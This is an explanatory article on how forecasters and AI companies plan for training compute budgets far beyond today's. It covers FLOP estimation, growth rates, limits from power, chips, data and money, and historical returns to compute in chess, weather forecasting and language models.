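# How forecasters and firms plan for far larger compute budgets

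## Compute, orders of magnitude and the planning problem

In artificial intelligence, *compute* is the arithmetic that computers carry out to build and run a model. A language model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, mostly by having the model predict the next word of a text and correcting its errors. Each step is a simple addition or multiplication, but training is expensive because it takes so many steps. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, puts the total at 18 billion billion steps for GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018, and at more than a million times that for GPT-4 five years later.

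Developers have kept raising these totals because models trained with more compute have kept performing better. Companies are now ordering data centres for training runs larger than any so far, and forecasters who want to know when AI might transform the economy reason about compute budgets a thousand to a trillion times today's. Nobody has observed what models trained on such budgets can do, so both groups must infer this from how much computing power the world can build, what past increases achieved, and how far the curves fitted to those increases can be trusted.

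### How compute is counted

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. *Training compute* is the total FLOP used to train one model. *Inference compute* is the FLOP used to run the finished model, whether for customers or for the developer itself. Inference compute has mattered more since developers began letting models work through intermediate steps before answering. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits that technique with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

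Totals this large are easier to handle as orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Three OOMs are a factor of 1,000, and twelve are a factor of a trillion. GPT-1 took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, has the highest estimate on record, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Our World in Data. That is 7.7 OOMs more than GPT-1.

Outsiders usually have to estimate such figures, and Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe two ways to do it. One is to count operations. Each connection in the network requires one multiplication and one addition for every word fragment the model processes. Calculating the corrections afterwards takes about twice as many operations, so training takes roughly 6 FLOP per connection per word fragment. A model with 100 billion connections trained on 10 trillion word fragments would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

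The other way starts from the hardware. It is the more useful one for planning, because each factor is something a company has to buy, engineer or wait for:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of that speed used × duration

Suppose a developer runs 30,000 H100s for 45 days. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s. If the chips average 40% of that speed, the run uses 30,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3.9 million seconds, or about 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is a little over twice GPT-4's total.

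Utilization is only 40% because chips often wait for data from memory and from other chips. In *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, the Microsoft executive Suleyman (2026) compares a training cluster to a room full of people with calculators who spend much of their time waiting for the next numbers. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as the typical range for large runs.

Most public figures on compute trace back to the databases of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. Epoch AI counts an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 32-bit numbers, a convention set out in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, although halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed. Some of the past growth in FLOP is therefore growth in lower-precision operations. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* treats most of the gain from lower precision as already captured by 2025.

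The second convention is to state error as a factor. Epoch AI's 90% interval is a factor of 3 either way when a developer has disclosed its chips and training time, a factor of 10 when the inputs are leaks or other weaker sources, and a factor of 31 for its best guesses. At the current growth rate of 5× a year, a factor of 10 equals about 17 months of growth, so one bad estimate for a leading model can move a projected date by more than a year.

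### Gigawatts and effective compute

Data centre builders tend to describe capacity in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts of electrical power. A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load. Epoch AI at one stage estimated that Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had about 1.1 GW of power, $35 billion in capital costs and the computing speed of roughly 700,000 H100s. One gigawatt of such hardware, running for 100 days at 40% of peak, performs about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough to train GPT-6 Astra twice.

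Leading chips do roughly 40% more work per watt each year, so the conversion rate between power and compute keeps changing. OpenAI has disclosed capacity of about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, which means its power roughly tripled each year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that its computing speed roughly quadrupled each year over the same period. Converting a gigawatt announcement into FLOP therefore requires knowing which chips will be installed, and for a site due in 2028 that may not be settled.

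Better algorithms also let a developer reach the same result with fewer operations. *Effective compute* accounts for this by measuring how much training compute older methods would have needed to match the result. Suleyman cites research in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8× gain in efficiency each year. Multiplied by 5× annual growth in actual FLOP, this makes effective compute grow about 14× a year.

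In April 2026 Suleyman forecast another 1,000× increase in effective compute by the end of 2028. Extending the existing trends in physical computation and better methods over the same 33 months gives around 1,400×, so the forecast amounts to a prediction that both trends will continue. Physical computation would grow only about 80×, and the rest would have to come from better methods. A company that planned to buy 1,000× more computation would overbuy by more than a factor of ten.

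### Current budgets and growth rates

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (version of 5 November 2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020 (90% interval 4× to 6×), doubling every 5.2 months. The supply of chips is growing more slowly. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that total computing capacity from AI chips had grown about 3.3× a year since 2022. Epoch AI's dashboard now features a different measure, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which has grown 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI notes that the signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

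The 2.5× figure is probably the better guide to the next few years. Total capacity is made up of past sales, so if sales keep growing at 2.5×, the growth of total capacity will slow towards 2.5× as well.

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis currently has the most computing capacity, at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

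The number of years compute takes to grow by a given number of orders of magnitude is that number divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. For growth of 5× a year that logarithm is 0.70, so three orders of magnitude take 3 ÷ 0.70 = 4.3 years.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Years for 3 OOMs | Years for 12 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute | 5× | 4.3 | 17 |
| Total capacity of AI chips | 3.3× | 5.8 | 23 |
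| Computing capacity of the largest site | 3.3× | 5.8 | 23 |
| AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 7.5 | 30 |
| Power of the largest site | 2.3× | 8.3 | 33 |

The right-hand column is a calculation, not a forecast. Training compute cannot outgrow the supply of chips forever, because the largest run would need a growing share of the world's hardware. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. At 40% of peak, that stock could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year, and GPT-6 Astra's training equals half a percent of that total. If the largest run grows 5× a year and the stock grows 2.5×, the share doubles annually and reaches 100% in about eight years. Seventeen years of 5× growth would require much faster growth in chip production.

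Even the first three OOMs would require a run a thousand times the size of GPT-6 Astra's. Lasting 100 days at 40% of peak, it would occupy about 275 million H100-equivalents, roughly eighteen times the January 2026 stock. The cost would rise by less than a factor of a thousand, since training costs have been growing 3.5× a year, which compounds to roughly 200× over the 4.3 years.

There are also reasons to doubt that growth of 5× a year will last that long. Epoch AI traces the growth mainly to more chips, faster chips and longer runs. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the scaling since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that overall growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers compensate with more chips. If "a third" means a third of the OOMs, losing that contribution would cut growth from 5× to about 2.9× a year, and three OOMs would take 6.4 years.

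Growth in the largest recorded training runs already appears to have slowed. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra used less than twice as much, whereas growth of 5× a year would have meant more than six times as much. The largest runs may have stopped growing so fast, or they may be missing from the data. About half of the models that Epoch AI classes as notable have no compute figure, and Our World in Data points out that many of these are the newest leading models.

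Suleyman describes a trillionfold rise in frontier training compute since 2010, from 10¹⁴ to over 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 6.3× a year. Our World in Data's trend for notable models over the same period is 4.3× a year, which compounds to only about three billionfold over fifteen years. The estimates probably differ because Suleyman's comparison starts with a small early model and ends with the very largest recent ones. Still, on his count, training compute has already grown by twelve orders of magnitude once, which makes a second such increase more plausible than it sounds.

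### The planning problem

Companies commit to data centres, power and chips one to five years before they can use them. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. At the trend of 5× a year, the training compute of leading models grows by a factor of about 29 in that time. Meta's Hyperion site is on a longer schedule, which Epoch AI's timeline shows going from no capacity in December 2024 to 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. The same trend gives a factor of about 130 over three years and about 3,000 over five.

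The people sizing these sites are choosing hardware for models one to three orders of magnitude beyond any that exist when they sign. Their evidence comes from smaller models and includes *scaling laws*, fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its compute, size and training data. They have no observations at the size they are paying for. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically, and they note that developers have still announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data-centre investment. Suleyman, who expects the scaling laws to hold, writes of the clusters under construction that "this is the apparatus that will settle the debate". That seems right, but it makes planning difficult because developers must spend the money before the debate is settled.

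Forecasters and companies ask different questions about this gap. A forecaster asks what a model trained on, say, 10³⁰ FLOP could do, and when somebody will train one. The answer can be a range of probabilities. A forecaster interested in *transformative AI* (AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did) also has to consider that it might take ten more OOMs. A company asks how much compute to buy and what to use it for. It rarely needs to look past the next three OOMs, but it has to commit to a definite quantity in a contract, and it loses money if it buys too much or too little.

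The company has the advantage that it can also use the chips for other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and development and inference. OpenAI ended that year with around 1.7 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year at 40% of peak, and training GPT-6 Astra would take about 4% of that. A company can therefore be wrong about what a thousandfold larger training run would achieve and still earn its money back, as long as customers want the inference. A forecaster might also predict a model's abilities exactly without helping the company estimate how many people will pay to use them.

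## How much computing power can be built, and by when

A growth rate for training compute describes what developers have managed to buy so far. Whether it continues depends on chips, electricity and money, and the field's best-known early extrapolation failed because of these constraints. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute", compared AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. Training compute had grown 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months, or about 11.5× a year (2^(12/3.4)). Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and his co-author set no end date for the trend but thought it could continue for several more years.

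OpenAI put AlexNet's training compute at 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. AlphaGo Zero took about 1.5 × 10²³. Growth of 11.5× a year from October 2017 would have led to a run of roughly 4 × 10³² FLOP by September 2026, about 450,000 times the 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP that GPT-6 Astra took. All the AI chips in the world in January 2026 would have needed more than 2,000 years to complete the extrapolated run. Actual growth from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-6 Astra was about 2.7× a year. The comparison is a little harsh because AlphaGo Zero was unusually large for its time, but an extrapolation starting from one-twentieth as much compute would still have overshot by a factor of more than 20,000.

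By OpenAI's figures, the largest runs of 2018 used hardware worth single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware, so OpenAI described absolute limits as far away. But if the hardware cost $5 million and performance per dollar improved 1.35× a year, costs would have grown 8.6× a year, passing $200 billion within five years and reaching $1 trillion in under six. Within weeks, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, questioned how long such growth could last.

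### Estimating one input at a time

Forecasters now tend to start by estimating how much of each input to a training run one developer could get by a given date. They convert each estimate into FLOP, and the smallest result is the limit on the run's size. Epoch AI used this method in a 2024 study of the largest run possible by 2030, which covered power, chips, data and communication delays between chips.

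The power estimate is an example of such a chain. US data centres had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024. Utilities and analysts forecast growth of around 15% a year, which would give 90 GW in 2030. Uses other than AI would grow 8% a year and take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch AI guessed that the largest company would hold a third of this and could put 80% of its share, about 8 GW, into one training run. The estimate is very sensitive to the growth rate because AI's capacity is calculated by subtracting one large number from another. If total capacity grew 20% a year instead of 15%, AI would get about 60 GW and the training run about 16 GW.

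To turn gigawatts into FLOP, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts at peak, including networking, cooling and other overheads, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected that by 2030 chips would do four times as much work per watt, 8-bit arithmetic would double that, and runs would last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed per FLOP by a factor of 24. A run using 5,000 times as much compute as Llama's would therefore need about 200 times as much power, or 6 GW.

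| Input | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across a US network of sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delays | n/a | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

(A token is a word fragment, or the equivalent amount of image or sound.)

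Finding the tightest limit takes more than picking the lowest row, because every row is a range. If power and chips each had a 50% chance of allowing a training run of a given size, and the two were independent, there would be only a 25% chance that both allowed it. Epoch AI therefore gave each input a probability distribution and included correlations between them, since heavy investment in chips would probably bring heavy investment in power too. It concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, were likely to be feasible by 2030. Power would be the tightest limit, followed by chips. Epoch AI did not try to determine whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars involved.

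The largest training runs have so far grown at about the rate that study assumed. Epoch AI took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP as the largest run of 2024 and assumed growth of 4× a year, which gives 8 × 10²⁶ for 2026, just under GPT-6 Astra's total. This is better evidence of how much developers chose to spend than of how large a run could be, because Epoch AI assumed that one run could use about a quarter of the world's AI chips for several months, and GPT-6 Astra used far less.

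### The limits in late 2026

**Power** looks like less of a constraint than it did in 2024. Dylan Patel, whose research firm SemiAnalysis tracks chip orders and data-centre construction, estimated in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (March 2026) that the US would add about 20 GW of capacity that year. If that is even roughly right, the 30 GW that Epoch AI had allotted to AI in the US for 2030 will arrive years early. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts of 5–6 GW each for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026. In nine months at 40% of peak, the Colossus 2 site could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is already within the range for a single campus in 2030.

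The grid is still slow to expand. Epoch AI put the typical wait for a new transmission line at about ten years and the queue to connect a new power plant at five. Companies can avoid much of this delay by generating power on site, which they can afford because electricity costs much less than the chips. Building gas plants for a cluster of H100s would have added about 20% to the hardware cost, and doing so for the chips of 2030 would add about 40%. Google has already paid deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029, according to Dylan Patel. The US has also built gas plants quickly before, adding a net 250 GW of gas-fired capacity between 2000 and 2010.

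**Chips** are now probably the tightest limit. In 2024 the shortages were in advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and in the high-bandwidth memory itself. Silicon wafers were plentiful, and Nvidia's H100s needed only about 5% of the relevant production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them, so AI could grow by taking over capacity from phones and PCs. Dylan Patel reports that by March 2026 Nvidia had become the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix, and that little capacity was left to take over. New chip factories take two to three years to build.

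Behind the factories stands a single supplier. Advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns onto a wafer, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Patel works out how many a gigawatt requires:

- A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 of the most advanced wafers, each of which passes through an EUV machine about 20 times. That makes 1.1 million passes.
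- Memory and other components bring the total to about 2 million.
- A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, or roughly 590,000 passes a year.
- A gigawatt a year therefore occupies about 3.5 machines.

Chipmakers own 250 to 300 extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. ASML can build about 70 a year and might reach 100 a year by 2030, which would bring the total to around 700. If all of them were used only for AI chips, they could support the production of 200 GW of new chips a year.

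That ceiling is about ten times Patel's figure for US additions in 2026, so it would start to limit additions around the end of the decade. It is too high in that phones and PCs will keep some of the machines, and too low in that Patel deliberately ignores improvements in the machines' speed, which has risen considerably in the past. The weakest assumption is probably the 100 machines a year. ASML and its suppliers have not yet tried to expand as fast as they can, and the machines for a gigawatt cost only $1.2 billion, against about $50 billion for the finished data centre. Somebody should therefore be willing to pay for more machines, although Patel argues that the suppliers of lasers and lenses would need years to respond.

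Chip supply can still rise quickly in the short run. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Of the inputs to computing power, observers disagree most about money. The Information describes capital, not compute, as the primary bottleneck. It combines Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt with a McKinsey projection of 156 GW of data-centre demand by 2030, for a total approaching $7 trillion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for the near term. Investors lent nearly $50 billion for a buildout that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion, and larger companies guaranteed much of the debt.

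The evidence supports Epoch AI's view for the next year or two. But another Epoch AI analysis, summarized on its data-centre page, found that capital spending by five large cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. From then on, the buildout would depend increasingly on lenders' confidence.

**Data** is the hardest limit to estimate. Under a common rule of thumb, a developer makes the best use of a given compute budget with about 20 tokens per parameter (the connections counted in the previous section). Training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, which at that ratio equals 0.3 × tokens². The indexed web holds around 500 trillion tokens, enough for a run of 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 1.3 quadrillion tokens, or 2.6 times the indexed web.

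Epoch AI expected images and video to add the equivalent of 400 trillion tokens, but its plausible range for the text equivalent of one image was 2 to 290 tokens. Developers can also have models write training data. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that generating this data would take about as much compute as the training itself, which would halve the size of the largest possible training run but still allow runs to grow. The shift towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, probably loosens the data limit further, because more compute produces more attempts.

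**Communication delays** are far from limiting a run of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Chips process training data in batches and must finish one before starting the next, so a run lasts at least as long as the number of batches times the minimum time for each. With batches of 60 million tokens, a run of this size has about 21 million batches, which allows 1.1 seconds per batch over nine months. Epoch AI put the minimum delay for a very large cluster at about 400 millionths of a second per layer of the network. At that rate a model could have 2,700 layers, and large models have had around a hundred.

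Splitting a training run between distant sites adds little delay. Epoch AI calculated that synchronizing data centres along 11,000 km of optical fibre would add 110 milliseconds per batch. The volume of data is a bigger obstacle, but companies can lay more fibre for a small fraction of what the chips cost. Developers already split runs to some extent. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro, each across several clusters.

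### The power for a thousandfold larger run

A training run of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use a thousand times as much compute as Grok 4's total. This example assumes the run lasts four months and uses H100s at 40% of peak speed.

1. In 120 days, or 10.4 million seconds, one H100 performs 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 10.4 million ≈ 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.
2. The run needs 5 × 10²⁹ ÷ 4.1 × 10²¹ ≈ 122 million chips.
3. At 1,700 watts each, they draw about 207 GW.

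That is about a sixth of US generating capacity. At a slightly higher utilization of 45%, the figure would be about 184 GW. A thousand times GPT-6 Astra's total would require nearly twice as much power.

Developers would build this with chips newer than those from 2022, though. OpenAI's 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 supported about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1,120 watts each. The table starts with that figure and then adds further improvements one at a time.

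| Assumption | Power needed |
|---|---|
| H100s, 16-bit arithmetic, four months | 207 GW |
| Chips as efficient as OpenAI's at the end of 2025 | 136 GW |
| Five more years of 40% annual gains in work per watt | 25 GW |
| 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed | 13 GW |
| Nine months instead of four | 6 GW |

The largest step comes from chips that do not exist yet, and a new cluster would get the full benefit only if all its chips were from the latest generation. Even so, the result is within reach of current plans. OpenAI expects its total capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI projects that, if past trends continue, the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 will draw 9 gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. On the assumptions in the fourth row, a machine of that size would finish the run in under six months.

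### Reasons to expect slower growth

Epoch AI's estimates imply that each tenfold increase in spending on compute adds about a year to a project. A developer can rent up to $30 million of compute almost at once. For up to about $1 billion, it buys chips and waits half a year. An investment of $3 billion requires a new data centre, which takes one to two years. An investment of $10–30 billion requires a very large site and perhaps a power plant, which takes two to three years, and one of $300 billion requires new chip factories, which take four to five years.

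Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase at once, because overestimating the returns would be ruinous. They would rather fund perhaps a tenfold increase, see what it earns, and then decide again. Longer lead times delay each of those decisions. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, which then had over $15 billion of compute, would reach a trillion dollars' worth around 2030 if its compute grew 2.2× a year. After accounting for the lengthening delays, Epoch AI put the date at about 2035.

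The direction of the argument is sound, but its numbers already look too pessimistic. Epoch AI used Meta's Hyperion as an example of a slow project, expected in late 2029 or 2030, but its current timeline has Hyperion online by January 2028. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, whereas the projection assumed 2.2×. Epoch AI also allowed that the added delay might be as little as four months per tenfold increase, and noted that xAI built the first Colossus site in 122 days. The projection covers a company's total compute, so single training runs could keep growing 5× a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share.

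Training runs cannot usefully get much longer. A developer that starts later can use better chips and methods, so beyond a certain length, a shorter run that starts later gives a better result. Suppose the run has to finish by a fixed date and lasts *x* years. Its result is proportional to *x* × e^(−*gx*), where *g* is the combined rate of progress, and this is highest when *x* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35×. At those rates, *g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

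Frontier training runs have been getting 1.4× longer each year and should reach that length around May 2027 (90% interval August 2025 to September 2029). If they then stop getting longer, growth in training compute would slow from 5× to about 3.6× a year. An earlier estimate had it slowing to 2.9×, because longer runs contributed more to growth over the whole period since 2018 than they have since 2020. Developers could make up the difference with more chips. If AI begins to speed up AI research, however, the useful length of a run would shrink, falling to under six months with algorithms improving 6× a year.

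The leading labs' share of world compute seems to be the hardest constraint to escape. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. Even with xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta included, the total is probably under half. The rest goes to recommendation systems, cloud customers, smaller developers and others.

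This has allowed the leaders to grow faster than the chip industry. OpenAI's computing power has roughly quadrupled each year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If two companies together hold 20% of the world's computing power and their share grows by a third each year, it doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. In practice their growth would slow before then, as other buyers bid for the same chips. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was still quadrupling each year and OpenAI's was tripling, so their room to keep outgrowing the industry is shrinking.

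Once the labs can no longer take a larger share of the world's AI chips, their compute can grow only as fast as world production. The performance of AI chips per dollar improves only 1.49× a year, so for compute to grow 4× a year, spending would have to rise 4 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 2.7× annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of world output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically. It does not expect a sudden halt, since even flat spending would add to the stock of chips for years. Growth in compute will more likely slow around the end of the decade, delaying whatever capabilities depend on more compute.

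### Industry projections and plans beyond the grid

Amodei, whose 2018 extrapolation was far too high, has projected much more computing power than these arguments suggest. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the industry was building 10–15 GW that year and that the amount built was roughly tripling annually. He put the additions at 30–40 GW in 2027, about 100 GW in 2028 and about 300 GW in 2029. At his price of $10–15 billion per gigawatt per year, the 2029 additions alone would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year to rent.

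The figure of 300 GW for 2029 was mental arithmetic in an interview, and it looks too high. Dylan Patel's count of lithography machines implies a maximum output of 200 GW in 2030, even if none of the machines were used to make phone chips. At $50 billion per gigawatt, 300 GW would also require $15 trillion of investment in a single year.

Tripling in gigawatts is also faster than the current trend. Newly sold computing power is growing 2.5× a year, on Epoch AI's figures, and work per watt about 1.4×, so the power that new chips need is growing only about 1.8× a year. At that rate, additions would rise from 10–15 GW in 2026 to roughly 55–85 GW in 2029. Additions could well be higher if demand keeps exceeding the chip industry's expectations, but 300 GW would need a sharp acceleration from a supply chain that has been slow to expand. Amodei himself expects the tripling to end eventually. He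 thinks AI may raise economic growth to 10–20% a year, and compute cannot outgrow the economy once it makes up most of economic output.

OpenAI's target fits more easily within the limit set by the supply of lithography machines. Sam Altman has said he wants to add a gigawatt of computing capacity a week by 2030. That is 52 GW a year, about a quarter of what all the machines could supply, and Dylan Patel considers it compatible with the number of machines expected.

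The most ambitious plans move data centres into orbit, where solar panels could power them without a grid connection. Elon Musk has talked of launching 100 GW a year. Dylan Patel does not expect chips in space to matter this decade. Whatever launches cost, moving to orbit would ease the shortages of power and land but not the shortage of chips. At Patel's ratio of 3.5 EUV machines per gigawatt, making the chips for 100 GW a year would occupy 350 machines, half of those likely to exist in 2030.

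A training run of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 530 times as much compute as GPT-6 Astra's. When it happens depends mostly on how fast the largest runs grow. If they keep growing 5× a year, the first run of this size would come in the second half of 2030. At 3.6× a year it would come in 2031, and at 2.5×, in line with growth in chip sales, in 2033.

A run much larger than that soon reaches the limits of the chip industry. Suppose one developer bought all 200 GW of chips that the world's EUV machines could support in 2030 and used them solely for one training run for nine months. On the most favourable assumptions in the power table, the run would total about 1.8 × 10³¹ FLOP. In 2024, Epoch AI reached a similar upper bound of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP by assuming that TSMC devoted all its advanced production to AI chips. That is about 19,000 times GPT-6 Astra's training compute, or 4.3 OOMs more.

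## What past increases in compute bought

Some fields have already had increases this large. Computing power grew nearly a trillionfold for weather forecasting at the US agency NOAA between 1956 and 2017, and a hundred-millionfold for chess programs between 1957 and 2019. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) used such histories to estimate how much the extra computing power helped.

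### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

Thompson and colleagues collected records of performance and computing power in five fields and fitted a straight line to each:

performance = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(computing power)

Here *b* is the gain from each tenfold increase. The last column of the table gives the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for.

| Field | Data points | Gain per tenfold increase | Variation explained |
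|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | 0.33°F less error | 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

Equal gains took equal multiples of computing power. In chess, each tenfold increase adds 242 Elo points, so a thousandfold increase adds 726, enough for a program to score about 98% against its earlier version. Gaining another 726 points takes another thousandfold increase, or a million times the original computing power. Falling chip prices used to offset much of the expense. Thompson and colleagues expect progress in many fields to slow as chips improve less quickly, because each equal gain would then cost close to ten times as much as the last.

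IBM's engineers used a rule like this to work out what hardware they needed to beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. They assumed that each tenfold increase in speed would add 200 Elo points. Their machine, Deep Blue, beat him in 1997. Go required much more computing power, and AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much as Deep Blue to beat a top player in 2016.

These linear trends cannot continue forever. NOAA's three-day temperature forecasts were off by 3.0°F on average in 2017. If each tenfold increase in compute kept reducing the error by 0.33°F, nine more would make the forecasts perfect, which nobody expects. In protein folding, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had already scored 92 out of 100, and if the trend held, little more than one more tenfold increase would bring the score to the maximum.

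The shares in the last column are less reliable than the shape of the curve, because fitting a line to historical data attributes to compute the effects of anything else that improved at the same time. Thompson and colleagues argue that compute was the cause, because people in these fields test its effect. NOAA, for instance, gives a forecasting model extra running time to see whether a larger computer would help. Such tests show that compute helps, but not how much of the historical improvement it produced.

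Thompson and colleagues cite a study that found a modern chess program running on a 1994 desktop PC would have played at Kasparov's level. Better software alone could have reached that level without Deep Blue's hardware, yet in the fitted line, factors other than compute account for only 12% of the variation. Thompson and colleagues say their estimates include the changes in algorithms needed to use more computing power.

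The protein result rests on five systems, and AlphaFold 2 had a new design as well as more compute. The BP figure looks weakest because it depends on separating two large trends that nearly cancel, which is very hard to do. BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which at 43 points per tenfold increase would have raised its drilling success rate by about 230 percentage points. That makes sense only alongside a second estimate, that the success rate would otherwise have fallen by 14 points each year as companies used up the easy sites.

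### Fourteen years of larger training runs

AI training compute has grown by a similar factor since 2010, when reading handwritten digits was a standard test for neural networks. The table shows a few of the steps.

Developers retire tests once models do well on them, so no single measure covers the whole period. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where guessing scores 25%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI sets its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The last row uses a different index, from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

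| Date | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Measured ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | AlexNet | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 15.3% error in naming objects in photographs, with five guesses; 26.2% for the runner-up |
| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | 1.5 × 10²³ | Go rating of 5,135; about 3,800 for the best human |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 44% on MMLU |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 86% on MMLU; ECI 126 |
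| February 2025 | Grok 3 | More than 10²⁶ | ECI 139 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | ECI 147 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 53 on the Artificial Analysis index; 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026 |

Training AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 took similar amounts of compute, within a factor of about two. That compute made AlphaGo Zero far better than any human at a single game, Go, and made GPT-3 mediocre at exams in 57 subjects. One can infer little about a model's ability from its compute total without also knowing what the developer trained it to do.

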